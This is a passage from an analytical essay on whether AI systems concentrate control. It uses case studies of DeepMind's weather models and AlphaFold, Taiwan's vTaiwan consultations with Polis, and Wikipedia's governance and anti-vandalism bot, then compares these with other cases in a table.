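If a forecast center averages five equally good models, each with a typical error of 100 km and a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' errors, the average has a typical error of about 77 km. With four models it is about 79 km, so losing one would hardly matter. But the hurricane models in use aren't equally good. Preliminary figures from the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy put the Google DeepMind model's average error in the 2025 Atlantic season at about 165 nautical miles for forecasts five days ahead, compared with about 360 for the main American global model. The better one supplier's model becomes, the more the center loses if that supplier withdraws. Google also needs observations from public agencies to start each forecast, which gives those agencies some leverage.

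AlphaFold's history shows that an owner can change the terms of access to a system. DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and later, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that scientists had spent decades collecting in a public database. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website with daily limits and a ban on commercial use. Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, was using the system to develop drugs.

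More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later. At about the same time, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies could also use. Alphabet had gained some control over access to a valuable tool, but competing teams could imitate the method and train on the same public data. Few of them could have done this if Alphabet had also owned the protein database.

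### Taiwan's consultations and Wikipedia

AI has only a modest role in Taiwan's online consultations and Wikipedia, the projects that Siddarth and colleagues admire.

Volunteers from the Taiwanese civic technology group g0v started vTaiwan in 2014 after a minister asked for a way to discuss new laws online. It has used Polis, open-source software in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. Users can't reply to statements, which removes one opportunity for arguments. Polis uses simple machine learning to group people who vote alike and look for statements that several groups support.

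Polis can give each statement a score by working out

(people who agree + 1) / (people who voted + 2)

for each group and multiplying the results. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20:

| | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 2 | 78% | 0.13 |
| Statement B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but Statement B has the higher score because both groups support it. The choice of score can therefore affect which proposals officials notice. Since the software is open, anyone who has the voting data can check the calculation or try another rule.

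vTaiwan's best-known consultation, in 2015, was about Uber. Participants broadly agreed that Uber drivers should have proper licences and insurance, and the government used this agreement in new rules. Uber suspended its service in 2017 after large fines, then returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-hire companies. By 2018 participants had discussed 26 issues through vTaiwan, and its supporters reported that about 80% had led to some government action.

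vTaiwan and Join, a separate government website, gave people more influence over the agenda but left final decisions with the government. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that its main flaw was that the government did not have to follow the results. Officials used it less in later years. Join gives the public a firmer right, since a petition with 5,000 signatures gets an official reply, but that reply can be a refusal.

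Wikipedia's volunteers have more direct authority. They write the articles, make most of the rules and choose the administrators who can block users or delete pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, owns the servers and the trademark. Volunteers help select about half of its trustees.

Volunteers also run some of Wikipedia's AI. ClueBot NG, which two of them introduced in 2010, uses a neural network to find and undo vandalism. They set it to wrongly undo no more than 0.1% of good edits, and at that setting it would catch about 40% of vandalism. Given 5,000 acts of vandalism and 95,000 good edits, it would undo about 2,000 acts of vandalism and 95 good edits. Anyone whose edit it removes by mistake can report the error and restore the edit.

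Volunteers have successfully opposed the Foundation too. In 2019 it banned an administrator known as Fram for a year without publishing the evidence. After protests, it let a committee of elected volunteers review the case. The committee lifted the ban, but Fram did not regain administrator powers. In June 2025 the Foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries when editors objected.

Wikipedia editors' strongest protection is that they can leave and take the text with them, because the site's licence lets anyone copy it. Many Spanish-language editors did so in 2002 and set up a rival encyclopedia, because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Wikipedia has never run commercial advertisements.

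Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but Sorin Adam Matei and Brian Britt found that about 1% of editors produced 77% of the content in its first ten years. A small group can therefore have a lot of influence even when anyone may join it. Readers and the people described in articles have less say than regular editors.

### Comparing the cases

| | Ownership | Alternatives | Right of refusal | Generality | Who gained control |
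|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in China | Many companies | Many for police, none for people in public | Almost none in public places | One task | Police, over the public |
| RealPage | One company | Limited where many landlords used it | Tenants could refuse a flat | One task | Landlords, over tenants, if the allegations were true |
| Google search and advertising | One company | Weak for websites and advertisers | Easy for searchers, costly for websites | Several related tasks | Google |
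| DeepMind's weather models | One company, but GraphCast is open | Several | Agencies can use other models | One task | Nobody to a large extent |
| AlphaFold | One company, with free access to many results | Several by late 2024 | Researchers can use other models | One task | Alphabet, for a time |
| Taiwan's consultations | Open software, with government making decisions | Elections, petitions and protests | Participation is voluntary | One task | Participants, over the agenda |
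| Wikipedia | Nonprofit, with freely reusable text | Anyone can copy it | Editors can leave or object | Each AI tool has one task | Active editors |

Ownership poorly predicts how much control each system concentrated. Alphabet owns the search business, the weather models and AlphaFold, but they concentrated control to very different degrees. Face recognition has the most owners and probably the most severe effects on individuals.

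The availability of alternatives better explains who gained control, provided the people affected have them. Chinese police could switch between many suppliers, but this gave the people they filmed no more freedom. By contrast, when scientists lost full access to AlphaFold, other teams built substitutes. Alternatives also make the right to refuse useful, since a tenant who can legally reject a flat gains little if the next landlord follows the same recommendation.

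Concentration of control is therefore most closely related to whether the people affected can realistically avoid the system or whoever uses it. This is partly true by definition, because a person who can easily avoid a system is less subject to its owner's decisions. But it is more informative than counting owners or goals, and it helps explain why courts tried to make Google and RealPage change how they dealt with competitors.

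The cases show that a narrow system can concentrate control, but they provide little evidence about whether a general one concentrates it more, because almost all of the systems are narrow. A fair test would compare narrow and general systems with similar users. For example, researchers could compare police forces that use only face recognition with similar forces that also use general-purpose agents to investigate and assign officers.

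These cases also cannot show how often narrow systems concentrate control. They were chosen because they illustrate different outcomes and because courts, researchers or journalists have examined them closely. A parcel-sorting system that affects nobody's rights would rarely get such scrutiny, and a secret surveillance system might not get it either. Estimating the frequency would require asking the same questions about every system in a random sample, perhaps drawn from government purchasing records and company software inventories.
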